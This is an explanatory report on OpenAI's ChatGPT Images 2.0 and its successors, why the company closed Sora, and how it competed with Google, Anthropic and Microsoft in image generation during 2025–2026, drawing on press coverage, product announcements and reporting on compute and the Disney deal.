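# ChatGPT Images 2.0 and OpenAI's competition with Google and Anthropic after the Sora shutdown

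## From Sora to Images 2.0: the events and the three companies

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image generator that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 21 April 2026. It creates pictures from typed descriptions and edits photographs that users upload. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hosted the launch, and six colleagues helped him introduce and demonstrate the product, according to the company's forum announcement, *Livestream starting now* (2026).

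Exactly four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and the social app of the same name. The company wanted to concentrate its staff and computers on fewer things, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Staff heard the news at a meeting on 24 March. Altman also handed oversight of safety and security to other executives that day so that he could focus on raising capital and securing data centres, though a month later he presented images on camera.

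It seems odd that OpenAI dropped Sora but gave Images 2.0 its chief executive's time. Both products generated visuals from typed requests and ran on scarce chips, and OpenAI's earlier image generator had become popular as a toy, much as Sora did. The explanations mostly involve competition from Google, which was putting pressure on OpenAI in the consumer market, and Anthropic, which was winning business customers.

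### Models, compute and price tiers

An image model is a neural network that has learned from a huge number of pictures and texts to produce new pictures on request. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which announced an image generator inside GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, gives a rough account of the company's approach. The network learned how pictures relate to words and to one another. One sample image in the announcement, a realistic view of a whiteboard, includes a small diagram of how such a system could work. Tokens, the small units into which these systems cut text and images, go into a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which predicts further tokens one after another. A diffusion stage then produces the pixels by refining random noise into an image step by step. The diagram is not a specification, but it fits the main selling point.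 Because the same model handles language and pictures, a user can ask for legible words in an image and then keep revising it in conversation.

A video model has to produce many frames and keep them consistent. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second requires 240 frames, and Sora 2, the version behind the app, added speech and sound effects. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a typical failure of older video models, in which a basketball player misses a shot and the ball jumps into the hoop anyway. In Sora 2's videos, the ball bounced off the backboard. OpenAI's researchers cared about this partly because a model that predicts how objects move may help train robots.

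Both kinds of model need compute, or processing capacity, which mostly comes from graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Training a model uses compute, and so does every request to it. When image generation first became popular in ChatGPT in March 2025, Altman said the demand was "melting" OpenAI's GPUs, and the company temporarily limited requests (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*).

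Developers can add Images 2.0 to their own software through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The model is named gpt-image-2 in the API, and OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for it. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked it for a crowded puzzle picture at 3840 by 2160 pixels, which he believed was the maximum size. The image used 13,342 tokens and cost about 40 cents.

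Everybody else either pays a monthly subscription or uses the free tier. The tiers bring in money and also ration compute, by setting how much each person can use and which version they get. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, when that image model was released, free users got a small quota and then dropped back to the older model, while subscribers got a larger quota. Pictures carried a visible watermark on the free tier and the mid-priced Pro plan, but not on Ultra, the top plan.

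### March 2025 to September 2026

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI put GPT-4o image generation into ChatGPT for free and paying users. Within days people were remaking their photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and Altman claimed a million new users in a single hour, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ghibli effect ChatGPT usage hits record after rollout of viral feature* (2025). In April OpenAI released the same technology to developers as gpt-image-1.

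In August, Google released an image model in its Gemini family, nicknamed Nano Banana. Google DeepMind's product manager Naina Raisinghani (2026) later called it "a viral sensation" in *Nano Banana 2*. Google had an interest in promoting its own product, but OpenAI's conduct over the following months suggests that its executives saw the model much the same way.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September, along with the Sora app, a feed of short generated videos in which users could include themselves and their friends. The app was free, by invitation only, and at first limited to iPhones in the United States and Canada. Willison (2025) guessed that day that OpenAI was emphasizing the feature for adding yourself to videos because ChatGPT's images had been so popular, since people like pictures of themselves. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Axios, citing TechCrunch,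 reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January.

Google's next release worried OpenAI more. Nano Banana Pro, released on 20 November, could put legible text in images, which image models had struggled with for years, and draw diagrams that made sense. Just after Thanksgiving, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for eight weeks of work on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released its next image model, GPT Image 1.5, on 16 December, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, presented it as part of the response. The memo was less than three weeks old, so it probably sped up work on the model rather than started it. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised images up to four times faster and cut the API price of image inputs and outputs by 20%. It also gave images their own section in ChatGPT's sidebar.

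Nano Banana 2 followed on 26 February 2026. Google offered it as a way to get the Pro model's abilities at higher speed.

OpenAI discontinued Sora on 24 March, one day short of a year after the GPT-4o image launch. A spokesperson linked the decision to growing demand for compute and said the research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, killing Disney deal* reported that ChatGPT would also stop making videos. Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but the companies were now winding down the partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

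Images 2.0 arrived on 21 April while Sora was still running. OpenAI switched off the Sora app and website five days later, on 26 April, and set 24 September as the last day of the API (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). It released Images 2.5, the successor to Images 2.0, on 8 September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the new version cut waiting times by up to half and made edits more precise. It also let users sketch a layout by hand for the model to finish. Adele Li, who leads the image product at OpenAI, hoped the results would no longer have a recognisable machine-made look, saying "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world" in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026).

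Between December 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI ended all access to Sora but did not cut back on image generation, releasing three image models.

### What the three companies sold in April 2026

OpenAI offered ChatGPT through a free tier, Plus and Pro plans for individuals, and plans for organisations. It also offered software developers Codex, a coding agent (a program that carries out programming tasks with some independence). OpenAI added Images 2.0 to both products. All ChatGPT and Codex users got the fast Instant mode, while Plus, Pro and Business subscribers also got the Thinking mode, which can search the web and check its own output, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Other software companies could buy access to the model through the API. On the same day, OpenAI started Codex Labs, a training service for organisations that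 want to adopt Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026).

Google could reach all the same groups, and it had more places to put an image model. It launched Nano Banana Pro in November with different outlets for different customers: the Gemini app and Search for consumers, Google Ads for advertisers, Slides and Vids for office subscribers, an API for developers, the Vertex AI cloud platform for large companies, and Flow for film-makers. It did the same with Nano Banana 2 in February. *Pro-level image generation gets faster and more accessible with Nano Banana 2* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) pitched the model to cloud customers on the day of its release. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) pitched it to developers, with a demonstration app that translates an advertisement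 for foreign markets and adapts its pictures to match. Google also had a video model, Veo 3.1. The Keyword described Veo as effectively the only large-scale video platform left after Sora, though it acknowledged that Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was catching up.

Anthropic had no model for generating images or video. It sold Claude, a family of language models and a chatbot, along with Claude Code for programming, Claude Cowork for office tasks and Claude Design for visual design. Claude could examine pictures, and Willison used it to look for the raccoon in his puzzles. Individuals could subscribe, but the terms were changing. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in the week of the Images 2.0 launch, Anthropic was testing the removal of Claude Code from its Pro plan for about 2% of new sign-ups. Anthropic competed with OpenAI for programmers and companies. When OpenAI moved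 compute from Sora towards coding tools and enterprise customers, The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown* described the plan as a copy of Anthropic's.

### Three readings of the launch

The most obvious reading is that OpenAI was defending ChatGPT's consumer lead against Google. Neowin treated the launch of Images 2.0 as an answer to Nano Banana 2, and the timing seems to fit. GPT Image 1.5 came 26 days after Nano Banana Pro, and Images 2.0 came 54 days after Nano Banana 2. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because two companies that each release a new image model every few months will appear to be answering each other whatever their motives.

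Images 2.0 can also be read as a tool for work, aimed at the business customers whom Anthropic was winning. OpenAI encouraged this reading. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a representative said the update was meant to make image generation "more usable for real work, not just visual experimentation". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) likewise described the release as part of an effort to appeal to professionals. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) pointed out that earlier image generators had pleased consumers but had too many flaws for wide use in business. Anthropic had won its business customers without an image model, however, which complicates this reading. OpenAI did not need one to match Anthropic's products, though it might still have wanted to offer businesses something that Anthropic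 lacked.

The last reading is that OpenAI wanted to impress investors. Journalists expected the company to go public, possibly before the end of 2026. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users in February, and another craze like the Ghibli one could raise that to a billion, which would appeal to buyers of the shares. This argument is a journalist's inference, from the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop 'Renaissance'*. OpenAI's silence on the point is weak evidence either way, since a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to say that it launched a product to improve its user figures.

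All of these explanations could be true together, because the same model can appeal to consumers, businesses and investors. The evidence can show which motive mattered more. The product's features, and OpenAI's choice of which customers got them, are more reliable evidence than executives' remarks, which are partly advertising, or leaked accounts, which come from people with interests of their own. Compute matters to every explanation, since OpenAI closed Sora partly to save compute and then used compute for images. Blind votes, in which people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made them, can show whether OpenAI caught up with Google, and benchmark tests can show at which tasks. Neither can show whether anyone switched chatbots as a result. Usage figures are better evidence of switching, but a jump in users would fit the consumer and investor explanations equally well.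 The business explanation depends on revenue and on what companies bought. Safety tests bear on how much risk of deepfakes and other misuse OpenAI accepted to release a more realistic image model when it did.

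## What Images 2.0 does and where OpenAI put it

Most of the improvements that OpenAI advertised in Images 2.0 matter more for work than for casual use. Someone making a cartoon of themselves can tolerate a garbled shop sign in the background, but a restaurant can't print a menu with misspelt dishes, and a teacher can't use a diagram whose arrows point at the wrong parts. Yet OpenAI gave the basic version to every ChatGPT user on the first day, including free users, so the features and the distribution seem aimed at somewhat different customers.

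### A request in Thinking mode

Suppose a café owner uploads a photograph of the shop and asks ChatGPT for a set of posters about a street festival next weekend, some in English and some in Korean. In Thinking mode, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before it answers) first reads the request and the photograph. It can then look up the festival online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, lists live web search among the features the mode adds to image generation. Without the search, the posters might carry last year's date, because the model's knowledge stops in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

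The system then works out how to arrange the elements of the image before it draws anything. It can produce up to eight images from one request. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* quotes OpenAI's promise that characters and objects would stay the same across the set and that the images could build on one another. Users previously had to request each image separately and hope that they matched. OpenAI's examples included page-long manga, a series of social media graphics and designs for the different rooms of a house, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

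The system can check its own pictures, according to OpenAI's developer forum post *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026). Separate safety filters examine the request and the result.

These steps can go wrong. When Axios asked for a mock newspaper with the site's latest headlines, ChatGPT first used old articles. On a second attempt it found the current ones, but the page looked like a mock-up rather than a finished newspaper. The reasoning also made some images take longer.

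Instant mode generates the image immediately, without research. The Decoder gave Instant and Thinking modes the same prompt, which asked for a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger and, behind them, a horse riding an astronaut. That last part is difficult because an image model has presumably been trained on thousands of pictures of people riding horses and none of horses riding people. Both modes handled the prompt well, but the Instant picture looked slightly artificial, while the Thinking one looked more like a real photograph.

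That was a single prompt, but it suggests that a free user who wanted one picture didn't miss much. The gap is wider for users who need current facts or a matching set of images, which OpenAI reserved for Thinking mode and which marketing departments need more often than casual users do.

### Specifications and the undisclosed architecture

Through the API, Images 2.0 produces pictures at up to 2K resolution, or roughly 2,000 pixels across. Larger sizes were in beta at launch and could give inconsistent results. Willison first tried his raccoon puzzle at the default settings, and neither he nor Claude could find a raccoon in the picture. When he raised the quality setting and increased the size to 3840 by 2160 pixels, which was in the beta range, a raccoon was easy to find in the bottom left corner. A developer who tried the model only once, at its defaults, could have underestimated it.

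Images 2.0 can make images with aspect ratios from 3:1 (wide) to 1:3 (tall). OpenAI suggested using the different formats for banners, presentation slides, phone screens and bookmarks. Advertisers need 3:1 banners much more often than people making pictures for fun.

OpenAI also reported "significant gains" in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali text, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. The Next Web put accuracy at about 99% in any language or script, but cautioned that independent tests would have to confirm the figure. Two years earlier, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had responded to a request for a Mexican menu in English with dishes such as "enchuita" and "burrto". Given the same request, the new model produced a menu that a restaurant could have used straight away, according to *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating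 text*.

OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and "GPT for images", but declined to tell journalists whether it refines random noise, predicts an image piece by piece, or combines the two, The Next Web reported. The whiteboard diagram from March 2025 doesn't establish how Images 2.0 works, because it appeared in the announcement of an earlier generator. Instant users also got sharper text and better photographs, so the improvement can't all have come from the reasoning in Thinking mode, and the image generator itself must have improved too.

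### Who got access on launch day

Subscribers to Go, a plan cheaper than Plus, got only Instant mode, as did free users. Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, seems not to have had Thinking mode yet, although The Next Web listed it among the plans that did. A customer who asked about Enterprise under OpenAI's forum announcement was told that Images 2.0 would come "soon" to Enterprise and Edu, the plan for universities.

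Free users got Images 2.0 before large companies did, which suggests that OpenAI didn't build it mainly to win those companies. The delay may have been because big organisations often want administrative controls before they switch on a new feature. Still, if OpenAI cared only about enterprise customers, it would probably have had the Enterprise plan ready at launch.

Codex is better evidence for the business explanation. Engadget noted that OpenAI had added image generation to the coding agent only a week earlier, and OpenAI added the new model on launch day. Codex users didn't need a separate API key, so a programmer could ask for a picture of an app's opening screen, choose between several versions, and have the same agent write the code for it. The Next Web considered this the most strategically important part of the launch. Anthropic had no image model of its own that would let Claude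 Code do the same, although it had released Claude Design a few days before.

OpenAI opened the API to developers on 21 April, though press reports disagreed about the date and The Next Web expected it in early May. In its forum announcement, OpenAI told developers that they could use gpt-image-2 "starting today". Its *Changelog* (2026), a dated record of API changes, lists the release under that day, for both generating and editing images. Willison also used the model through the API that day, before OpenAI had added the model's name to the software library he relied on.

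The first version of the API service included batch processing, which lets customers submit many requests at once and collect the results later at half price. This is mainly useful for large jobs, such as a shop processing thousands of product photographs. On 12 May OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API and recommended gpt-image-2 as one of the replacements, so some businesses had to move to a newer model.

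Images 2.0 was weaker on capacity. One developer complained under the forum announcement that OpenAI's highest limit was 250 images a minute, while Google allowed the same developer 5,000 requests a minute to Nano Banana 2. This is one customer's account, and OpenAI may have raised the limit for others. But for a company that generates pictures in bulk, a twentyfold difference in limits could easily matter more than a difference in quality.

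### "A language, not decoration"

OpenAI presented Images 2.0 as a tool for conveying information. "Images are a language, not decoration," it wrote in the launch announcement, quoted by PetaPixel. It compared a good image to a good sentence and suggested that a picture could explain a mechanism or make an argument. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI promised accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams. It told developers that the release was for work in which pictures have to be "accurate, readable, on-brand, localized". eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) described OpenAI as no longer pitching a toy.

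The sample pictures suggest that OpenAI had mainly designers, marketers and teachers in mind. One shows a classroom blackboard with a proof that consecutive odd numbers, starting from one, add up to perfect squares. Another advertises a matcha bar opening in Brooklyn Heights, and a third, in Korean, promotes stays in a traditional house. Others show film posters, a display of branded clothing and a shelf of art books with titles in several Indian languages. Only the Codex integration directly reached the programmers OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for.

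Reviewers mostly ignored OpenAI's pitch of Images 2.0 as a model for "real work". Axios used it to make a sympathy card for a friend whose cat had died, put wedding photographs into an old-fashioned album, turn pictures of a softball player and a young footballer into trading cards, and remove the clutter from a photograph of a bedroom. Engadget asked for a cat in the pixel style of an old Pokémon game and then for a four-page manga about the cat's day out. Journalists who write for general readers tend to choose tests like these, so the tests are little evidence of OpenAI's intentions. They do show that the model was also fun to use at home.

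### What it did badly

According to BestHub's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launches, Outperforming Google’s Nano Banana*, OpenAI admitted at launch that the model had trouble with tasks that require a full understanding of physical objects, such as origami instructions or a Rubik's Cube, and with surfaces that are hidden or face away from the viewer. It could also fail on very dense, repetitive textures like sand. OpenAI advised users to check the arrows and part labels in diagrams by hand.

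That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the promise of accurate scientific diagrams. A diagram without reliable labels is little more than decoration, and someone who doesn't already know the subject can't check it.

A wrongly labelled map of Africa that circulated in the summer shows the danger. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, discussed the map, which had appeared in a presentation. A Reuters analysis had found a watermark from OpenAI's tools on it. One commenter complained that none of the outlines was in the right place and that the line for one invented country led nowhere. Another thought that people had also failed, because nobody had checked the map. The post does not identify the model version, so an older generator than Images 2.0 may have drawn it.

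Other complaints were smaller. A mahjong guide that Axios requested was accurate but lacked polish. A user in the *Livestream starting now* thread tried sprite sheets, the grids of small drawings that make up a video game character's movements, and found them equal to Gemini's or slightly worse. The user's earlier sheets had come out mangled, but these did not.

When Engadget asked ChatGPT to give its pixel cat a transparent background, ChatGPT did so but also changed the cat. This problem matters more to professionals, because designers need transparency whenever they place a logo or a figure on top of something else. Developers couldn't get transparent backgrounds at all, because the API version didn't support them. Cloudflare's *gpt-image-2*, a page for customers who use the model through Cloudflare's platform, directed them back to GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI added the feature, as a preview,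 on 20 August. Four months is a long time for a product that OpenAI sold as ready for production to lack such a basic feature.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

Images 2.5 dealt with some of these problems in September. OpenAI cut the wait and made the model better at changing only what the user asked for and at preserving earlier edits through a long conversation. Users could also place a comment directly on the part of the picture they wanted to change, instead of describing where it was.

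The new features in the ChatGPT app were aimed at consumers. OpenAI suggested using Sketch, the drawing tool, for the layout of a room, the outline of an outfit or "just a funny doodle". Templates gave beginners a form to fill in for a poster or a piece of merchandise. People could also share the prompt behind an image for others to try with their own photographs. OpenAI's example was a prompt, already going viral, that showed users as they would have looked in the 1980s. Prompt sharing seems designed to produce another craze like the Ghibli one. Adele Li told Axios that Sketch and the templates were meant to get people more involved in making a picture, "rather than them being a passive force".

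OpenAI's templates also covered flyers and product photographs, which a small business might want, so its turn toward consumers wasn't complete. Axios tested the release on a cat portrait and a friend's next tattoo, but also on a logo for its coverage of the 2028 Olympics. The first logo was underwhelming, but a later one, with the sun behind a city skyline, was good enough for ChatGPT to apply to a range of merchandise.

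OpenAI continued to pursue professional work in the API, where it split the model in two. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, the default, made better pictures than gpt-image-2 in half the time. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst took longer but gave tighter control over edits, for jobs such as finished advertising campaigns. Both had two new quality settings above the old maximum, according to OpenAI's changelog. Casual users have no reason to care about any of this. OpenAI seems to have concluded that one model could serve both groups if it offered doodles and shared prompts in the app and precision settings in the API.

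The next version was again aimed at professional use. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026), OpenAI promised "more professional visuals" and another 50% gain in speed. It also introduced GIFs, which are short looping animations, and suggested using them to animate a brand's mascot or a product photograph. This was a small return to moving pictures, six weeks after OpenAI had closed the last access to Sora. Developers also got SVG files, which store a drawing as shapes instead of pixels, so a company can enlarge its logo to billboard size without blurring it.

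### Canva, Adobe and Microsoft

Many professionals could use OpenAI's image models without opening ChatGPT. On launch day, the design software company Canva announced that gpt-image-2 would soon come to its Canva AI 2.0 product. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) reproduced the post, in which Canva promised that customers would be able to edit the generated pictures like any other design. Adobe later added the Images 2.5 models to Firefly, its AI studio for creative work, citing their speed and their ability to keep images sharp through repeated changes, according to i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 delivers sharper details, faster generation and precise editing*.

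These arrangements fit the work explanation well, because Canva and Adobe already had the customers OpenAI described in its pitch. The Next Web, however, described the combination of images and Codex as a challenge to Canva and to Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites. OpenAI was therefore supplying Canva with a model while building a product that might take some of Canva's users.

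Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved in the opposite direction by adding its own image models to its products. In early 2025 it made the images for its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant almost entirely with OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). That November it added MAI-Image-1 to Bing Image Creator as an alternative to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). In March 2026, a month before Images 2.0, it began to roll out a stronger successor, MAI-Image-2, in Copilot and Bing, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2*.

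By July, Bing Image Creator ran entirely on Microsoft's technology. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Announces New Model Variants, Minor Shift Away from OpenAI* reported that Microsoft was also using its new model in PowerPoint and OneDrive. PowerPoint was probably the bigger loss for OpenAI, because people use it to make charts and slides for work, which is what OpenAI had said Images 2.0 was for. Bing's users mostly want a picture for its own sake.

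Microsoft had started to leave before Images 2.0 existed as a product, so it can't have been reacting to the model's flaws. Speed and running costs are a likelier motive. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* advertised a fast version of a later Microsoft model as 2.8 times quicker than gpt-image-2 at medium quality, and 72% more efficient. Microsoft chose the terms of that comparison, and OpenAI's own newer models were also much faster than gpt-image-2. But Microsoft puts image generation into software used by hundreds of millions of people, so it has good reason to care about the cost of each picture. Images 2.0 did not persuade it to keep paying OpenAI for image generation in Bing.

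## Why OpenAI closed Sora and kept image generation

Cost comes up in nearly every account of why OpenAI closed Sora. Sora lost money, but it seems to have mattered more that it took up chips other teams at OpenAI wanted. Image generation also needed a lot of chips, perhaps more than Sora did. OpenAI seems to have kept image generation because a new model was almost ready and because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users who could use it.

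### From "code red" to "side quests"

Google was the competitor Altman was worried about when he sent his code red memo in late 2025. Its latest Gemini model had topped public leaderboards, and Altman wanted staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. That work included image generation, and OpenAI released an image model within the eight weeks Altman had set. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote on Substack that the company had designed ChatGPT's chat window for text, so pictures needed a separate space that worked like a "creative studio". Goldman reported that this space came with preset filters and trending prompts, so executives apparently had ordinary consumers in mind.

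The memo doesn't seem to have held Sora back. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to a three-year deal with Disney to put the studio's characters into Sora videos, which is hard to reconcile with an order to drop everything except ChatGPT. Tech Brew also noticed that OpenAI kept launching new projects at about the same rate. Internal memos like this are partly meant to make people work harder, so this one is better evidence of what worried Altman than of what OpenAI stopped doing.

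About seven weeks before the closure, Simo said in an interview on ACCESS that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT, according to the newsletter Sources. The hint is more informative than the praise, because she had no need to mention a plan that OpenAI wasn't considering.

By mid-March Simo was worried about Anthropic. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told a company-wide meeting, according to Quartz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. She called Anthropic's gains with programmers and businesses a "wake-up call" and said that OpenAI had to "nail productivity". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were already identifying lower-priority work, and staff would learn within weeks which projects would be affected. Simo said the company was acting as if it were in a code red. The Information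 also reported her remarks.

Simo had reasons to make the threat sound urgent. She was preparing people for cuts, and a team may be more willing to give up its project if a competitor is winning. With a stock market listing in prospect, talk of focus would probably also please investors if it leaked. Martin Peers of The Information wondered how much investors would care, given that OpenAI looked like "an oasis of calm" next to Elon Musk's companies.

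Tech Brew's own partial list of side quests included the Sora feed, a web browser called Atlas, shopping tools, a health product, humanoid robots, an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and the devices that the designer Jony Ive was working on. Image generation wasn't on the list. OpenAI didn't drop every listed project, though. The adult mode was still going ahead, and Altman indicated that the company would continue with hardware.

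Sora's prospects didn't look especially bad at that point either. Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to add video to ChatGPT, much as Simo had hinted. On 24 March the company dropped both the idea and the Sora app. A general wish for focus doesn't explain why executives gave up on video entirely within a couple of weeks.

### Compute for Spud

OpenAI gave only a brief public explanation. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was discontinuing the Sora app and API as "we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora researchers would work on robotics. Kayla Wood, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave The Verge the same wording, according to an excerpt on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The statement did not mention Sora's shrinking audience or its legal troubles, which a company planning a stock market listing would be reluctant to discuss.

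Leaked accounts are consistent with the statement about compute. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, said executives had debated Sora's future for some time. One anonymous source in the report said the app needed so much compute that it left other teams with less.

The *Journal* published a longer investigation a few days later. Wallstreetcn's *From Limelight to Abrupt Exit* (2026) summarises it in detail, although it dates the Disney deal a year too early. An internal OpenAI dashboard tracked each team's compute, and some employees were surprised at Sora's share. Sora earned little, and work on it did not improve the company's language models. Meanwhile, OpenAI needed compute for a new model, code-named Spud, which it wanted for coding and business products.

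On the day of the closure, Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had completed the initial development of Spud, its next major family of models. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processing capacity to running Spud before it announced the closure. If so, OpenAI was short of chips for serving a nearly finished model to customers, and Sora was using the same kind of chips to generate clips.

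The *Journal*'s investigation also helps explain what happened to video in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team had proposed training a new model for ChatGPT video, but the cost was so high that OpenAI cancelled video generation altogether. OpenAI probably did need a new model to stay in video. Sora 2 Pro, the more advanced version of Sora 2, ranked 19th on the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of video models, well behind models from Google, ByteDance, xAI and Kling. Keeping Sora would therefore have meant paying for both the existing app and a large training run.

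OpenAI released Images 2.0 four weeks after announcing the Sora shutdown, so it must have finished or nearly finished training the model by the time of the announcement. Cancelling it then would have saved little of the compute needed to train it, whereas cancelling the next video model saved all of that model's training compute. This is an inference from the dates, but it explains why OpenAI treated the two products differently better than a general preference for work over fun does.

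The reporters' sources had their own interests. Someone whose team was short of chips had reason to describe Sora as wasteful, and someone at Disney had reason to describe OpenAI as a bad partner. The main point about compute is still fairly secure, because Reuters and the *Journal* each had sources for it and OpenAI said much the same on the record. According to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, an OpenAI spokesperson told the *Journal* that "disciplined focus" on where the company used its compute would help it serve businesses and developers.

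Altman gave slightly different reasons to different audiences. In a letter to staff, he described the closure as a hard but necessary sacrifice and thanked them for accepting it, Wallstreetcn reported. Later he said, "I love Sora", but that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. That is a much bigger ambition than catching up with Anthropic's coding tools, and it sounds better to investors. In the same remarks, Altman praised Disney, which he still hoped to work with.

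In July, Altman told the podcast *Relentless* that he had made himself "addicted" to TikTok to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. He deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reported the story under a headline that gave the same reason for Sora's closure, but the article attributed the closure to compute. None of OpenAI's statements from March mentions addiction. By July, OpenAI also had a new product to promote, a device designed with Ive and meant to counter endless scrolling.

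Robotics is the least convincing part of the official explanation. Tech Brew had listed humanoid robots among the company's side quests about a week earlier, and robots were even further from earning money than video was. The likely difference is that a research project, unlike Sora, doesn't have to serve hundreds of thousands of people every day, so OpenAI could keep the researchers and still free most of the chips.

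### Disney's billion dollars

OpenAI lost its agreement with Disney when it closed Sora. Under the deal, announced in December 2025, Disney would license more than 200 characters for three years and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors in February that short Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+, according to Wallstreetcn. The companies were also discussing the use of ChatGPT throughout Disney.

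The agreement also helped OpenAI against Google. According to *AI plot twist* (Oreskovic, 2026), it would have given OpenAI an exclusive right to use the characters in its products. The day before the companies announced the agreement, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging copyright infringement.

Disney got almost no warning that OpenAI was closing Sora. On the evening of Monday 23 March, teams from the two companies met to work on a project linked to Sora. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was abandoning the product. "It was a big rug-pull," a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld. The *Journal* reported that many Disney executives heard less than an hour before the public announcement on Tuesday. Both accounts could be true, since the project team may have heard first.

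Disney hadn't paid anything. Two people told Reuters that the companies had never completed the transaction, and Sources called the arrangement a handshake deal. Michael Traube of the law firm Hughes Hubbard, who was not involved in the deal, said OpenAI probably had no obligation to warn Disney. He noted that Disney was missing from OpenAI's latest funding round and speculated that OpenAI might have deliberately slowed the paperwork once the closure seemed likely. Reuters reported that OpenAI executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, so at least some of them must have known the deal was at risk.

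Disney's planned $1 billion investment is a reason to doubt that OpenAI closed Sora simply to save money. At the reported loss of $1 million a day, it would have covered Sora for 1,000 days, or almost the whole three-year licence. The comparison is imperfect because Disney would have received shares in return, and OpenAI could sell shares to other investors. Still, if OpenAI had mainly needed cash, it would have had good reason to keep Sora open at least until Disney paid, whereas it had less reason to wait if it mainly needed chips, because Disney's money couldn't immediately produce more of them.

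OpenAI also gave up a partnership with Disney that would have helped its image generator. In Disney's announcement, Altman said the partnership would let both "Sora and ChatGPT Images" expand what people could create. ChatGPT users could have made licensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, an attraction Google couldn't match. OpenAI and Disney could in principle have kept the part of the deal that covered images. Reuters reported that they were discussing other ways to work together, and Altman later said the same. But Wallstreetcn reported that Disney was also consulting more than a dozen other partners about AI tools.

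### The price of a clip and the price of a picture

Most articles about the closure repeat the estimate that Sora lost $1 million a day. The figure comes from the *Journal*, which, as quoted by Kotaku, attributes it to a single "person familiar with the matter". It isn't clear whether the loss covered only the computers that made the clips or also salaries and training.

According to the *Journal*, Sora peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000. At that level, a loss of $1 million a day averaged at least $2 per daily user, or about $60 a month. That was about three times the $20 a month that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber paid for Sora and everything else in ChatGPT.

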